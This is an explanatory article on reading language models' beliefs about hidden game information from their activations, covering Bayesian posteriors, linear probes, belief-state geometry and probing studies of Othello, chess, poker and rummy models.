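# Reading a language model's beliefs about hidden information in games from its activations

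## Games with hidden information, beliefs and probes

A game has hidden information when a player must act without seeing something that affects the outcome, such as an opponent's card, strategy or secret role. Poker is a familiar example, and negotiators face the same problem when they make an offer without knowing the least the other side would accept. A large language model, a program trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next, can also play such games. A researcher writes the rules and the history of play into a prompt, and the model replies with a move. Playing well requires some estimate of the hidden information. Researchers look for that estimate in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing its reply. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the hidden quantity from the activations, and they check its predictions against the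 truth, which the game's designer knows.

The general name for the hidden quantity is a latent variable: something that affects the game but that the player cannot observe.

### Incomplete and imperfect information

Game theorists distinguish imperfect information from incomplete information. A player with imperfect information knows the rules but has not seen every move, where moves include chance events such as the deal of the cards. A player with incomplete information does not fully know the rules, which include the other players' payoffs and available strategies. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, warned readers not to confuse the two. His example of incomplete information was two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs.

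This kind of ignorance seems to lead to an infinite regress. The first firm's price depends on what it expects the second firm's costs to be, but also on what it thinks the second firm expects the first firm's costs to be, and so on. Harsanyi avoided the regress by giving each player a type, which covers everything private about them: their costs, their resources and what they know about the other players. Chance draws the types at the start from a probability distribution that everybody knows, and each player learns only their own type. This replaces an unknown rule with an unseen chance move, so the game now has complete but imperfect information. Harsanyi also assumed that each player assigns probabilities to everything they don't know and maximises their expected payoff.

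Research on probing uses the terms more loosely. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, trained probes on three language models and applied "incomplete information" to opponents with unknown payoffs, to opponents whose fixed habits of play the model has to discover, and to a variant of poker that they also describe as an imperfect-information game. They acknowledge that this is broader than Harsanyi's sense. The choice of term matters little, because his construction turns a game of incomplete information into one of imperfect information, and in both the player has to estimate a latent variable from evidence.

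### Beliefs in game theory

In game theory, a belief is a probability distribution over latent variables that is good enough to base decisions on. *Sequential Equilibria* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) made such beliefs part of what it means to solve a game. Its criterion requires every decision to belong to an optimal strategy for the rest of the game, and checking this requires specifying what the player thinks has happened so far. The positions that a player cannot tell apart form an information set. Bonanno's *A characterization of sequential equilibrium in terms of AGM belief revision* restates the definition of a system of beliefs as a probability distribution over the positions in each information set. If a player holds the 4 from a deck of twenty cards against a single opponent, the information set at the deal contains nineteen positions, one for each card the opponent might hold, and before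 any betting the belief gives each of them a probability of 1/19.

Control theory explains why a probability distribution over the hidden states is enough for choosing actions. Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, treated systems whose state the controller cannot fully observe. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973) studies a similar problem, using the example of machine maintenance, where the controller sees only outputs that depend, partly by chance, on the machine's internal state. For a given finite number of remaining decisions, the best achievable payoff depends only on the current probabilities of the states. The controller can therefore discard past observations once it has used them to update the probabilities. MIT's *6.231 Dynamic Programming Lecture 7* lists this conditional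 distribution as a sufficient statistic, which means that it keeps all the information relevant to the decision.

The result also applies directly to play against an opponent with fixed habits. If the opponent adapts, a player must also predict how the opponent will respond, which is why the Kreps and Wilson solution pairs a system of beliefs with a full set of strategies.

### A worked example

In one of Sobotka and colleagues' prompts, the model plays a repeated game in which both sides choose A or B each round. The prompt states that the opponent is one of two types. Type 1 plays A with probability 0.28, and type 2 plays A with probability 0.63. The opponent's type never changes, and its choices don't depend on earlier rounds. The prompt does not say how common each type is, so this example assumes that both are equally likely at the start. This starting distribution is called the prior.

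Now the opponent plays A. Bayes' rule weights each type by how well it predicted the action:

P(type 2 | A) = (0.5 × 0.63) / (0.5 × 0.63 + 0.5 × 0.28) = 0.315 / 0.455 ≈ 0.69.

This is the posterior, the probability distribution over a latent variable obtained by applying Bayes' rule to the prior and the evidence so far. The arithmetic is easier with odds. Every A multiplies the odds on type 2 by 0.63/0.28 = 2.25, and every B multiplies them by 0.37/0.72, or about 0.51. If the opponent's first three actions are A, B, A, the posterior changes as follows.

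| Actions seen | Odds on type 2 | Posterior on type 2 | Chance that the next action is A |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.455 |
| A | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.522 |
| A, B | 1.16 | 0.54 | 0.468 |
| A, B, A | 2.60 | 0.72 | 0.533 |

The last column averages the two types' habits, weighted by the posterior. Suppose a player scores one point for matching the opponent's next action. The best response, the action with the highest expected payoff given a belief about the opponent, is A after the first round, B after the second and A after the third. A player who saw the same actions in a different order, such as B, A, A, would end with the same posterior and should make the same move.

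The row for A, B also shows why a belief has to be a distribution. Type 2 is the better guess there, at 0.54, and usually plays A, so a player who kept only that guess would choose A. That player would score fewer points on average than one who used the full distribution and chose B, because type 1 is nearly as likely and favours B more strongly than type 2 favours A.

Even an ideal Bayesian reasoner often guesses the latent variable, here the opponent's type, incorrectly. After one action, it guesses type 2 if it saw A and type 1 if it saw B. This is right in 63% of games against type 2 and 72% of games against type 1, or 67.5% over an even mix. The ideal reasoner's accuracy is the best attainable accuracy from the same evidence. It rises slowly, to about 69% after two actions, 75% after three and 85% after eight.

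A raw score means little without this ceiling, because identifying the right type in 67% of games is close to the best possible result after one action but a poor result after eight. On 800 test games, chance alone moves a score of this size by a percentage point or two, so a classifier that reached 80% after one action, well above the ceiling, would almost certainly have found some trace of the answer in the prompt.

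### From words to activations

A researcher can try to learn a model's estimate of hidden information by prompting the model to put it into words. Gandhi, Sadigh and Goodman (2023) did this in *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models*, using prompts that contained worked demonstrations. In one of their small games, a player named Bob sees which of two states the world is in and acts on it. A second player, Gopher, sees only Bob's action and has to infer the state. The demonstration goes through the possible states, works out what Bob's action would be worth to him in each, and compares the results to form a belief. The model then follows the same procedure in a new game and writes out its belief. An estimate given in words, called a stated belief, may or may not match anything in the computation that produces the model's moves, and checking this requires the model's activations.

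A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, several dozen in a large model. Each layer computes something from the current vector at a position and adds the result back to it, so the vector at each position is a running total of what the layers have contributed so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The vectors that the layers produce while processing text are the model's activations, or hidden states.

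The attention mechanism in each layer carries information between positions only forwards, so the vector at a given token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. Only the vector at the last token of the prompt can therefore draw on the whole prompt. After the final layer, the model turns this vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities for the first token of output. Sobotka and colleagues instructed the models to answer with only the chosen move. In the simplest games the move is a single letter, so the first token of output is the choice between A and B. They took their activations from the last token of the prompt for this reason. Any information that affects the choice has to reach the vector there by the end of the final layer.

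The information a probe looks for may not have reached a given layer yet, because attention can bring it in from earlier positions at later layers. A probe that finds nothing at layer 10 therefore does not show that the model lacks the information. For this reason, Sobotka and colleagues treated the layer as another setting to search over, trying every tenth layer from 10 to 60 in their two larger models and layers 5, 10, 15 and 20 in the smallest.

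### The linear probe

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a chosen variable from frozen activations. "Frozen" means that the language model itself does not change during the training. If *h* is the activation vector, with *d* numbers in it, the probe computes

f(h) = Wh + b,

where W is a matrix with one row of *d* weights for each possible value of the latent variable, and b adds a constant to each score. For the two opponent types this yields two scores. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by their sum. Scores of 0 for type 1 and 0.96 for type 2 become 0.28 and 0.72, which happens to be the posterior after A, B, A.

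Training adjusts W and b to reduce the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the true value. If the probe assigns type 2 a probability of 0.72, the loss is 0.33 when the opponent is type 2 and 1.27 when it is type 1. The training labels contain only the opponent's type, not the posterior, but the loss still pushes the probe towards the posterior. Suppose that the opponent is type 2 in 72% of a large set of games that open with A, B, A. Predicting 0.72 in all of them gives an average loss of 0.59, the lowest that any constant prediction can achieve. Predicting 0.90 gives an average loss of 0.72, and predicting 0.50 gives 0.69. A probe can therefore learn to approximate the posterior from type labels alone, provided that the activations hold the necessary information in a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

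The probe outputs a decoded belief, which Sobotka and colleagues call an "internal belief". They stress that this definition does not assume that the model uses the estimate when it picks a move. They keep the probe linear partly because a more flexible classifier might compute the answer from whatever the activations contain. They also note that the components of a layer begin by applying a linear map to the residual stream, so the model's later steps can easily access whatever a linear probe can recover.

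With thousands of weights per type, a probe can memorize a few thousand labels. Researchers guard against this by dividing the games into separate sets. For the repeated games, Sobotka and colleagues collected 4,000 independent plays and used 2,600 (65%) for training, 600 (15%) for validation and 800 (20%) for testing. The validation games are used to choose settings such as the layer, the learning rate and the length of training. The reported scores come from the test games, which are not used for training or for choosing settings.

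When the latent variable is a category, such as a type or a card, accuracy serves as the score. Sometimes the target is itself a probability distribution, as when the probe has to recover how often the opponent plays A without a list of candidate types. Sobotka and colleagues then measure the error by total variation distance, half the summed absolute difference between two distributions:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|.

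Total variation (TV) distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. With two actions, it equals the absolute difference between the two probabilities of A, so a probe that outputs 0.55 for an opponent whose true rate is 0.63 is off by 0.08. The two types in the example are 0.35 apart. With an even prior, the best possible accuracy at identifying the opponent's type from one action is ½(1 + TV), or 0.675 in this example.

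### Why games suit this work

Training a probe requires the right answer for every example, and claims in ordinary text often lack a reliable answer key. Sobotka and colleagues point out that some earlier methods searched for a direction of "truth" in a model's activations without any labels because labels were so hard to get. For the same reason, others have judged a candidate belief by further criteria, such as whether it is coherent or whether the model uses it. The program that runs a game draws the opponent's type or deals the card and records the result, so the label is correct by construction. Researchers can produce thousands more labels by playing more games.

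A justified belief can differ from the recorded truth. The opponent is type 1 in 28% of games that open with A, B, A, but even in those games an ideal reasoner justifiably assigns a probability of 0.72 to type 2. A fair test of a model's reasoning therefore compares the decoded belief with the posterior as well as with the label. For the two-type opponent, the posterior can be computed directly because the prompt states how each type plays and only the prior has to be assumed. This is harder in poker among language models, because the dealer's record shows which card the opponent held, but no rule states how likely that opponent was to bet 15 chips with a 4 in hand. Sobotka and colleagues had to estimate such probabilities from the opposing model itself, by telling it that it held each card in turn and reading off how likely it then was to make the bet.

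## Why a sequence predictor should track what it cannot see

Language models learn from text that rarely includes the hidden facts behind it. A transcript of a card game, for example, may show every bet but never a folded hand. The theory of prediction implies that a model still needs some estimate of those facts to predict the next token well. Researchers have tested this mostly on small models and artificial data, where they can compute the correct posterior at every token.

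### The argument step by step

Training lowers a language model's cross-entropy loss on the next token. Like a perfectly trained probe, a perfectly trained model would therefore output the true probability p(x | h) of each possible next token x given the history h.

Now suppose that a latent variable z influences the tokens. The rules of probability then require

p(x | h) = Σ_z p(x | z, h) p(z | h).

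The first factor is the probability of x if z were known, and the second is the posterior. In the two-type game, the probability that the next action is A is 0.28 + 0.35b, where b is the posterior on type 2. This probability differs between histories with different posteriors, so a perfect predictor of this game has to distinguish them internally.

With more than two types, the next prediction no longer determines the posterior. Suppose three types play A with probability 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A player who is certain of the middle type and a player who thinks the other two equally likely both expect an A with probability 0.5. If an A follows, the first player still expects 0.5, but the second now expects 0.68. A distinction that doesn't affect the next prediction may therefore change one several tokens later. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry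 in their Residual Stream*, argue from cases like this that a model trained only on the next token should keep information about the whole future.

The argument therefore applies only to the part of the posterior that affects the prediction of some future token. If two types of opponent would always play identically, a predictor can merge them without losing accuracy.

The argument also has a gap when applied to transformers. A recurrent network passes a vector of fixed size from one token to the next, so that vector has to contain everything the network will need later. A transformer can look back at the earlier tokens instead. In the three-type game, it could output 0.5 now, store nothing that separates the two beliefs at this position, and recount the A's when the next prediction requires it. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World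 Models*, conclude that next-token training alone does not guarantee a vector that summarises the past. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about ordinary forward-only transformers. Teoh and colleagues add a second training goal, predicting the model's own next final-layer vector from the current one and the next token, and prove that a model which meets both goals perfectly has such a summary. For ordinary transformers, Shai and colleagues only hypothesise that the information is present somewhere across the layers at each position.

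### Why the code might be linear

Predictions are linear in the belief, so a belief halfway between two others gives a prediction halfway between theirs. The same holds for the probability of any longer continuation. A model that stored the posterior along a few directions of the residual stream could therefore compute any of these probabilities as a weighted sum, and a linear probe could recover the posterior.

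This makes a linear code convenient but not necessary. The model converts its scores to probabilities with a softmax, so a weighted sum of the final activations has to yield log probabilities, and the log of an average is not the average of the logs. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) derives a token's score as an average of log posterior probabilities plus correction terms, one of which depends on both the context and the token. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) argues for a linear code of the log posterior, but one of its assumptions is that the context leaves almost no doubt about the latent variable, which games with hidden information violate by design.

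Shai and colleagues cite a counterexample: a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves one of their prediction tasks perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Only experiments can settle whether ordinary training produces a linear code.

### The predicted shape and the fit

A hidden Markov model has a hidden state that changes at random from step to step, and it emits a token at each step. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on one called Mess3, which has three states and three tokens, A, B and C. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) repeated the experiment with settings that are easy to follow by hand. At each step, the state stays the same with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The token matches the new state with probability 0.85, and each of the other two tokens has probability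 0.075.

An observer who knows these numbers but has seen no tokens gives each state a probability of 1/3. After an A, the belief becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). The state may then move, which brings the belief closer to uniform, at (0.77, 0.11, 0.11). If the next token is B, Bayes' rule gives (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). The order B, A would swap the first two numbers. Order matters here because the state can move, which makes older tokens weaker evidence about the current state. It made no difference against an opponent of fixed type.

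A belief about three possible states consists of three probabilities that sum to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token squeezes the triangle into a smaller region closer to one corner. Over many tokens, this produces a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself. If the activations encode the belief linearly, the same fractal should appear in them.

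To look for the fractal, Shai and colleagues recorded the 64 numbers in the final residual stream for every possible input sequence and fitted a linear regression from them to the three probabilities. The projected activations reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, which means a typical miss of around 0.02. The error stayed similar when they fitted the regression on a fifth of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

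Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that the beliefs and next-token probabilities for Mess3 are linear transformations of each other, so a linear probe finds both or neither. The second process that Shai and colleagues used is more informative. It repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and an observer has to work out where in the cycle the process is. This gives 36 distinct beliefs, many of which imply the same next-token prediction.

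Distances between the beliefs recovered from the model's activations closely tracked distances between the true beliefs, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.95. Distances between next-token predictions gave a much weaker fit, with an R² of 0.31. Recovering the beliefs this well required combining the activations of all layers, because no single layer contained the full geometry. A search over one layer at a time, like the one Sobotka and colleagues ran, could miss an estimate spread across layers.

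### Replications and extensions

The 2024 experiments showed that the beliefs were present, but not how the model computed them. Bayesian updating goes through the tokens one at a time, whereas attention handles all the earlier tokens in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) studied a single-layer transformer and found that attention follows a cruder rule. It starts from the long-run frequency of each state and adds a correction for each earlier token, as if that token were the only evidence. The corrections shrink exponentially the further back the token is.

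For the sequence A, B above, the formula gives (0.51, 0.63, −0.14), while Bayes' rule gives (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). The third value is negative, so it cannot be a probability, and later computation has to correct the result. After attention, the activations form a fractal that differs from the Bayesian one, and they come close to it only after the second half of the layer. A probe partway through a network may therefore find a distorted posterior that later steps correct.

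Farrugia-Roberts studied how the representation develops during training in 16 transformers of about 142,000 parameters each. Over 10 million training steps, ten times as many as in the original study, the probe's error and the gap between the model's loss and the best possible loss both fell, roughly following a power law. In one run extended to 100 million steps, the probe's error started rising at around 50 million and then began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that a finite transformer cannot express the exact posterior, so it settles on a nearby approximation after passing closer to the exact posterior earlier in training.

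Games often hide several things at once, such as the cards of two opponents. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five hidden processes into one stream of tokens, without marking the separate processes in the data. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, but tracking each process separately takes only 10. About 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the trained model's activations, and the directions for different processes were nearly at right angles to each other.

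They then replaced a share of the tokens with random ones, which makes the beliefs about the five processes depend on each other, so tracking each process separately becomes inaccurate. The models still tracked the processes separately early in training, and those trained with heavier noise added dimensions only later. This matters for card games, where the hands are not independent because no two players can hold the same card. A model could keep a fair estimate of each hand without tracking how the hands depend on each other.

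### A latent variable planted in ordinary text

In these experiments, the hidden process accounts for everything in the data. Real text has many other influences, and no researcher can write down a correct posterior for them all. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, avoided this problem by adding one artificial influence to text from another language model, Gemma-2-2B. At each token, Jerpelea steered Gemma by adding a vector to its activations. The vector pointed in one of eight unrelated directions from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many separate features.

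The latent variable was the choice of direction, which had eight possible values arranged in a ring. At each token the variable kept its value with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of the two neighbouring values, so it held each value for about 20 tokens on average. A single token of text carried only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about the variable, enough to shift the odds by roughly 5 to 10%.

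Jerpelea then trained a transformer with 110 million parameters from scratch on 400,000 of these documents, each 256 tokens long. For comparison, an ideal observer, given the ring and the writing model's behaviour under each direction, computed the exact posterior. A linear regression on the best layer's activations explained about half the variance in that posterior (R² = 0.49). The regression's top-ranked state was the true one 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for random guessing.

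Much of that score does not depend on the ring. Jerpelea trained a control model on text with the same eight directions, but where each switch could go to any other direction, not just a neighbour. On the original documents, it reached an R² of 0.41 and an accuracy of 52%. It could recognise the current direction from its effect on the text, and knowledge of the ring seems to have added only the remaining 0.08 of R². In line with this, the two models scored the same on the part of each document before the first switch, where knowing the ring cannot help. A model trained on unsteered text had a low R², although it still guessed the state more accurately than chance.

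The study covers only one arrangement of states and one writing model, and Jerpelea did not alter the activations to see whether the predictions changed. Even so, its setup is closer to a language model's normal training than the artificial processes are, and the fit is correspondingly looser.

### Where the argument stops

The argument describes a perfect predictor, but ignoring a latent variable can raise a model's loss only slightly. In the two-type game, a model that ignores the history and always gives A a probability of 0.455 has an average loss of 0.689. Knowing the opponent's type would lower the loss only to 0.626. If tokens of this kind made up a thousandth of the training text, knowing the type would lower the overall loss by about 0.00006, so a model can predict text very well in general without tracking the opponent's type.

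Imperfect models may also merge states that, in theory, they should keep separate. In games where the players see everything, such as chess and Othello, Shai and colleagues identify the belief state with the board position. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether sequence models, including ones for Othello, generalise according to that state. They adapted the models to small artificial tasks whose answers depended only on the state, and checked whether inputs with the same state received the same answers. The models tended instead to group positions by their legal next moves. Two boards can allow the same moves now but different moves later, so an optimal predictor would distinguish them. A model trained on poker could similarly group an opponent's cards by which bet is likely to come next, and a probe for the exact card would then do poorly.

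A general-purpose model that meets an unfamiliar game in a prompt has a harder task than any of these small transformers, because it has to infer both how the process works and what state it is currently in. Balcells and colleagues tested this with six open models of up to 9 billion parameters. They filled the prompts with 20,000 letters from hidden Markov models, most of which they designed for the study. Linear probes recovered the correct posterior with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of process, the activations contained more information about the posterior than next-token probabilities could explain.

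Those figures come from favourable conditions. Balcells and colleagues chose 40 processes of a kind that language models predict well, and fitted the probes only to positions after the first 15,000 tokens. The models' predictions took 5,000 to 10,000 tokens to settle, and the decoded beliefs were visibly coarser early in the sequence. Even at the end, the model in their main analysis typically predicted no better than a rule that is given the process but uses only the last three to five letters, although the model's activations contained enough information to do better.

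A player's own moves also change what comes next, whereas an observer has no effect on a hidden Markov model. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the theory to agents that exchange information, and treats each agent's belief as part of the belief state of the whole system. A single game also supplies little data, since thirty rounds of A and B contain far less evidence than 15,000 letters. A game prompt can make up for some of this by stating the rules and sometimes the opponent's possible habits. Balcells and colleagues gave their models only the letters, so their results do not show how much such a description helps.

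## Models trained only on game records

A single prompt contains little data. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a small transformer on millions of records of one game, so that the rules stay the same and only the state of play differs. The best-known experiments of this kind used board games in which nothing is hidden from the players.

### Boards that the moves determine

In Othello, players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each new disc flips the opposing discs that it encloses. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training records listed only the squares played, with no boards, colours or rules. Training reduced the rate at which the model's top prediction was illegal from 93.29% to 0.01%. Memorized games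 cannot explain this, because a model trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares, not much better than the error of about 27% on an untrained network. A two-layer probe, a small neural network that can compute more than a weighted sum, lowered the error to 1.7%.

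Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because they labelled discs by colour. Othello-GPT encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a single weighted sum cannot give its colour on every turn. With the labels mine, yours and empty, a linear probe's accuracy rose from 90.9% at the earliest layer to 99.6% near the last. Nanda and colleagues also added the probe's directions to the activations to flip a disc in the encoded board. This reduced the average number of errors in the model's predictions, measured against the legal moves on the altered board, from 2.7 to 0.1. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven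 language models and concluded that all of them had learned the board layout.

In these experiments, the moves determine the board, so the correct posterior gives one position a probability of 1. The probes show that a transformer can track a state that never appears in its input, but not that it can assign probabilities to several possible states.

*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) introduced uncertainty by training models on two variants of Othello at once. In one variant, for example, a move flips only the two outermost discs of an enclosed row. Many openings are legal in both variants but lead to different boards, so the variant is a latent variable. The best prediction averages the move probabilities under the two variants, weighted by the posterior probability of each variant. If a move is legal in both variants, but the first has eight legal moves and the second has ten,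 seeing that move multiplies the odds of the first variant by 10/8.

The models' predictions scored at least 0.98 on a scale where 1 matches the ideal and 0 is a uniform guess. Chawla and colleagues also found where the middle layers encode the variant. Steering the activations there changed which rules the model applied to an ambiguous opening, while a matched control did not. But when the variants differed sharply, the model committed to one early instead of continuing to treat both as possible.

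### Player skill in chess

Records of human games also reflect the players' skill, which the rules do not determine. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two transformers on 16 million online chess games, written as strings of moves such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The larger one, with 50 million parameters, played legal moves 99.8% of the time, and linear probes on its activations classified 99.6% of squares correctly.

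The strings did not include the players' Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength. Weaker players make more mistakes, so a model that estimated the ratings could predict the next move better.

Karvonen first trained a linear probe to predict White's rating from the activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. Most of the ratings lay between 1550 and 1900, so a guess near the middle was usually close. Karvonen therefore trained a probe to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 instead. It was right 90.5% of the time on the trained model and 69.3% on an untrained one.

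A probe can learn to detect some signs of skill even in a network with random weights, because the network's activations still carry the moves in scrambled form. Only the 21 points of accuracy above that baseline reflect what the trained model learned. Nobody knows the best attainable accuracy, because no formula gives the posterior over ratings after thirty turns of human play. Leaving out players with middling ratings makes the task easier than judging skill in an ordinary game.

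Karvonen then tested whether the model's play depends on the estimate. Karvonen subtracted the average activations in 2,000 low-skill games from those in 2,000 high-skill games, then added the resulting "skill vector" to the model's activations while it played against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish. The win rate rose from 69.6% to 72.3% in games from the normal starting position, and from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves.

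Karvonen's explanation is that random moves resemble weak play, so the model predicts that the weak play will continue. Consistent with this, the skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low skill. In games from the normal position, subtracting the skill vector lowered the win rate to 11.9%, but this is weaker evidence than an improvement, because many kinds of interference would make play worse and far fewer would improve it. A vector taken from the probe's weights worked almost as well as the averaged one, raising the win rate after random moves to 42.2%.

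The chess model is the clearest case here of a transformer that infers a latent variable and uses it. It estimates the skill of whoever is making the moves, including the side the model itself is playing, so the estimate is not just a belief about an opponent. The later chess models Maia-2 and Maia-3 receive a skill rating as input, so they don't need to infer it. *Playing Dumb* (2026) studies Maia-2, and *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) studies Maia-3.

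### Hand strength in poker

Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, applied the same approach to Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which each player holds two private cards and all players share up to five face-up cards. They could not find a large set of complete records, so they simulated over two million six-player hands. Each simulated player bet according to its equity (its estimated chance of winning) and a randomly drawn style that set, for example, how often it bluffed. A player's bets were therefore evidence of both its cards and its style.

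The model had the same design as the smallest version of GPT-2, with 87 million parameters. Kamel and colleagues describe its training as both pretraining and fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether it started from GPT-2's published weights. They moved some tokens in each record to later in the sequence, after a marker, and trained the model to predict only those tokens. The model could therefore use some of the later play to fill a gap, which is not possible in the next-token training that the theory of belief states assumes.

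They first probed for hand rank, the category (such as a pair or two pair) that a player's cards form with the community cards. A linear probe identified it about 80% of the time and a two-layer probe about 98%, usually from among four categories. Hand rank can be worked out from cards in the text, so it is more like the Othello board than an opponent's hand.

The gap between the two probes is also hard to interpret. Recognising a pair means checking whether two cards match, which a two-layer probe can do by itself if the activations only list the cards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same concern about the original Othello probes. Li and colleagues partly answered it by showing that their two-layer probe did little better than a linear one on an untrained network. Kamel and colleagues report no such comparison.

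Kamel and colleagues' equity probe comes closer to testing for beliefs about hidden information. They removed all private cards except player one's from the records and trained a two-layer probe to predict equity as estimated by simulation. The predictions correlated with the simulated values at 0.59, which corresponds to about 35% of the variance. The researchers conclude that the model developed some internal representation of hand strength despite the incomplete information.

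Player one's own cards could account for a correlation of 0.59. Before any board cards appear, a pair of aces beats a single random hand about 85% of the time, while a 7 and a 2 of different suits win only about 35% of the time. The same effect appears in a simpler game, in which two players each draw a card from a deck numbered 1 to 20 and the higher card wins. A player holding card *k* wins with probability (*k* − 1)/19. This formula uses no information about the opponent, yet its predictions have a correlation of 0.61 with the actual results. Hold'em equity is a different quantity, so the similarity to 0.59 is a coincidence, but the example shows that a correlation of this size requires no inference about the opponent.

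Kamel and colleagues do not specify whether their equity simulations used the opponents' actual cards or random ones. If the cards were random, equity depends only on player one's cards, the board and the number of opponents, so even a perfect equity probe would not show what the model believes about the other hands.

The results by layer also suggest player one's cards as the source of the signal. The correlation of 0.59 comes from layer 0, the earliest layer Kamel and colleagues probed, and the signal faded in deeper layers. In Othello, accuracy rose with depth, and *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in a model trained for that study. Karvonen's skill probe did best at the final layer. A quantity that takes several steps to work out should become easier to decode as the layers carry out those steps. Inferring an opponent's hand from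 the betting takes several steps, because the meaning of a bet depends on who made it, how large it was and which cards were on the board. An early peak is more consistent with a probe that mostly picks up the visible cards.

Kamel and colleagues attribute the decline to an "information bottleneck", in which deeper layers discard whatever is not needed to predict tokens. They count equity among the "input variables" that fade in this way, which fits the simpler reading. But their explanation is hard to reconcile with their data. The simulated players bet according to their equity, so equity is very useful for predicting a bet and, by this explanation, should be kept. It could still fade if the later layers had already converted it into a predicted action.

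They list four limitations: the amount of data, the shortage of rare hands such as straights and flushes, the simplicity of the simulated players, and the lack of a second dataset. The list does not include player one's visible cards. They also caution that the results may not extend to other hidden variables. In an appendix, they argue that the model should encode a range, which in poker means a probability distribution over the hands an opponent might hold. They propose linear probes for ranges and edits to the activations, but leave extracting these beliefs to future work.

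To test the equity claim, researchers could train another predictor on player one's cards and the board alone, and count only what the activations add to its score. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) calls this score the floor. Researchers could also keep the cards fixed and change only the betting. If the model infers anything about the other hands, the decoded equity should fall when an opponent raises instead of checking.

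### An opponent's hand in rummy

*IRumAI* (Mohan, 2026) probed directly for the opponent's cards and compared the result with a floor of this kind. In two-player Indian rummy, each player holds 13 cards from a standard deck and tries to arrange them all into sequences and sets. On each turn, a player takes either the top card of a face-up pile or an unseen card from the deck, and then discards a card face up. Players cannot see each other's hands, but they can see each other's discards and any cards taken from the face-up pile.

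Mohan's network has about 580,000 parameters and, unlike a language model, takes a grid of facts about the 52 cards as input and outputs a move. It first learned to imitate a rule-based program from 10,000 recorded games. It then played against simpler programs and was rewarded for winning and for reducing its unmatched cards. No part of the training rewarded it for predicting the opponent's hand.

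Mohan recorded the network's activations at every decision in 6,000 games and fitted a linear probe with one output for each card. Mohan put each game entirely into either the training set or the test set, so that nearly identical positions would not appear in both. The table gives AUC and top-13 recall. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a card in the opponent's hand higher than a card elsewhere. Top-13 recall is the share of the opponent's hand found among the 13 highest-scoring cards.

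| Method | AUC | Top-13 recall | Cards found out of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.500 | 24.9% | 3.2 |
| Card counting | 0.710 | 37.3% | 4.8 |
| Linear probe | 0.744 | 47.2% | 6.1 |

Card counting rules out the player's own hand and the discarded cards, and treats all the others as equally likely. It is a better baseline than random guessing because the network's input already marks which cards the player has seen, so a probe could easily beat random guessing even if the network only passed its input along. Card counting accounts for 0.210 of the probe's 0.244 advantage in AUC over random guessing. The probe beats card counting by the remaining 0.034, and by 9.9 points of recall, or about 1.3 more cards correctly identified per hand.

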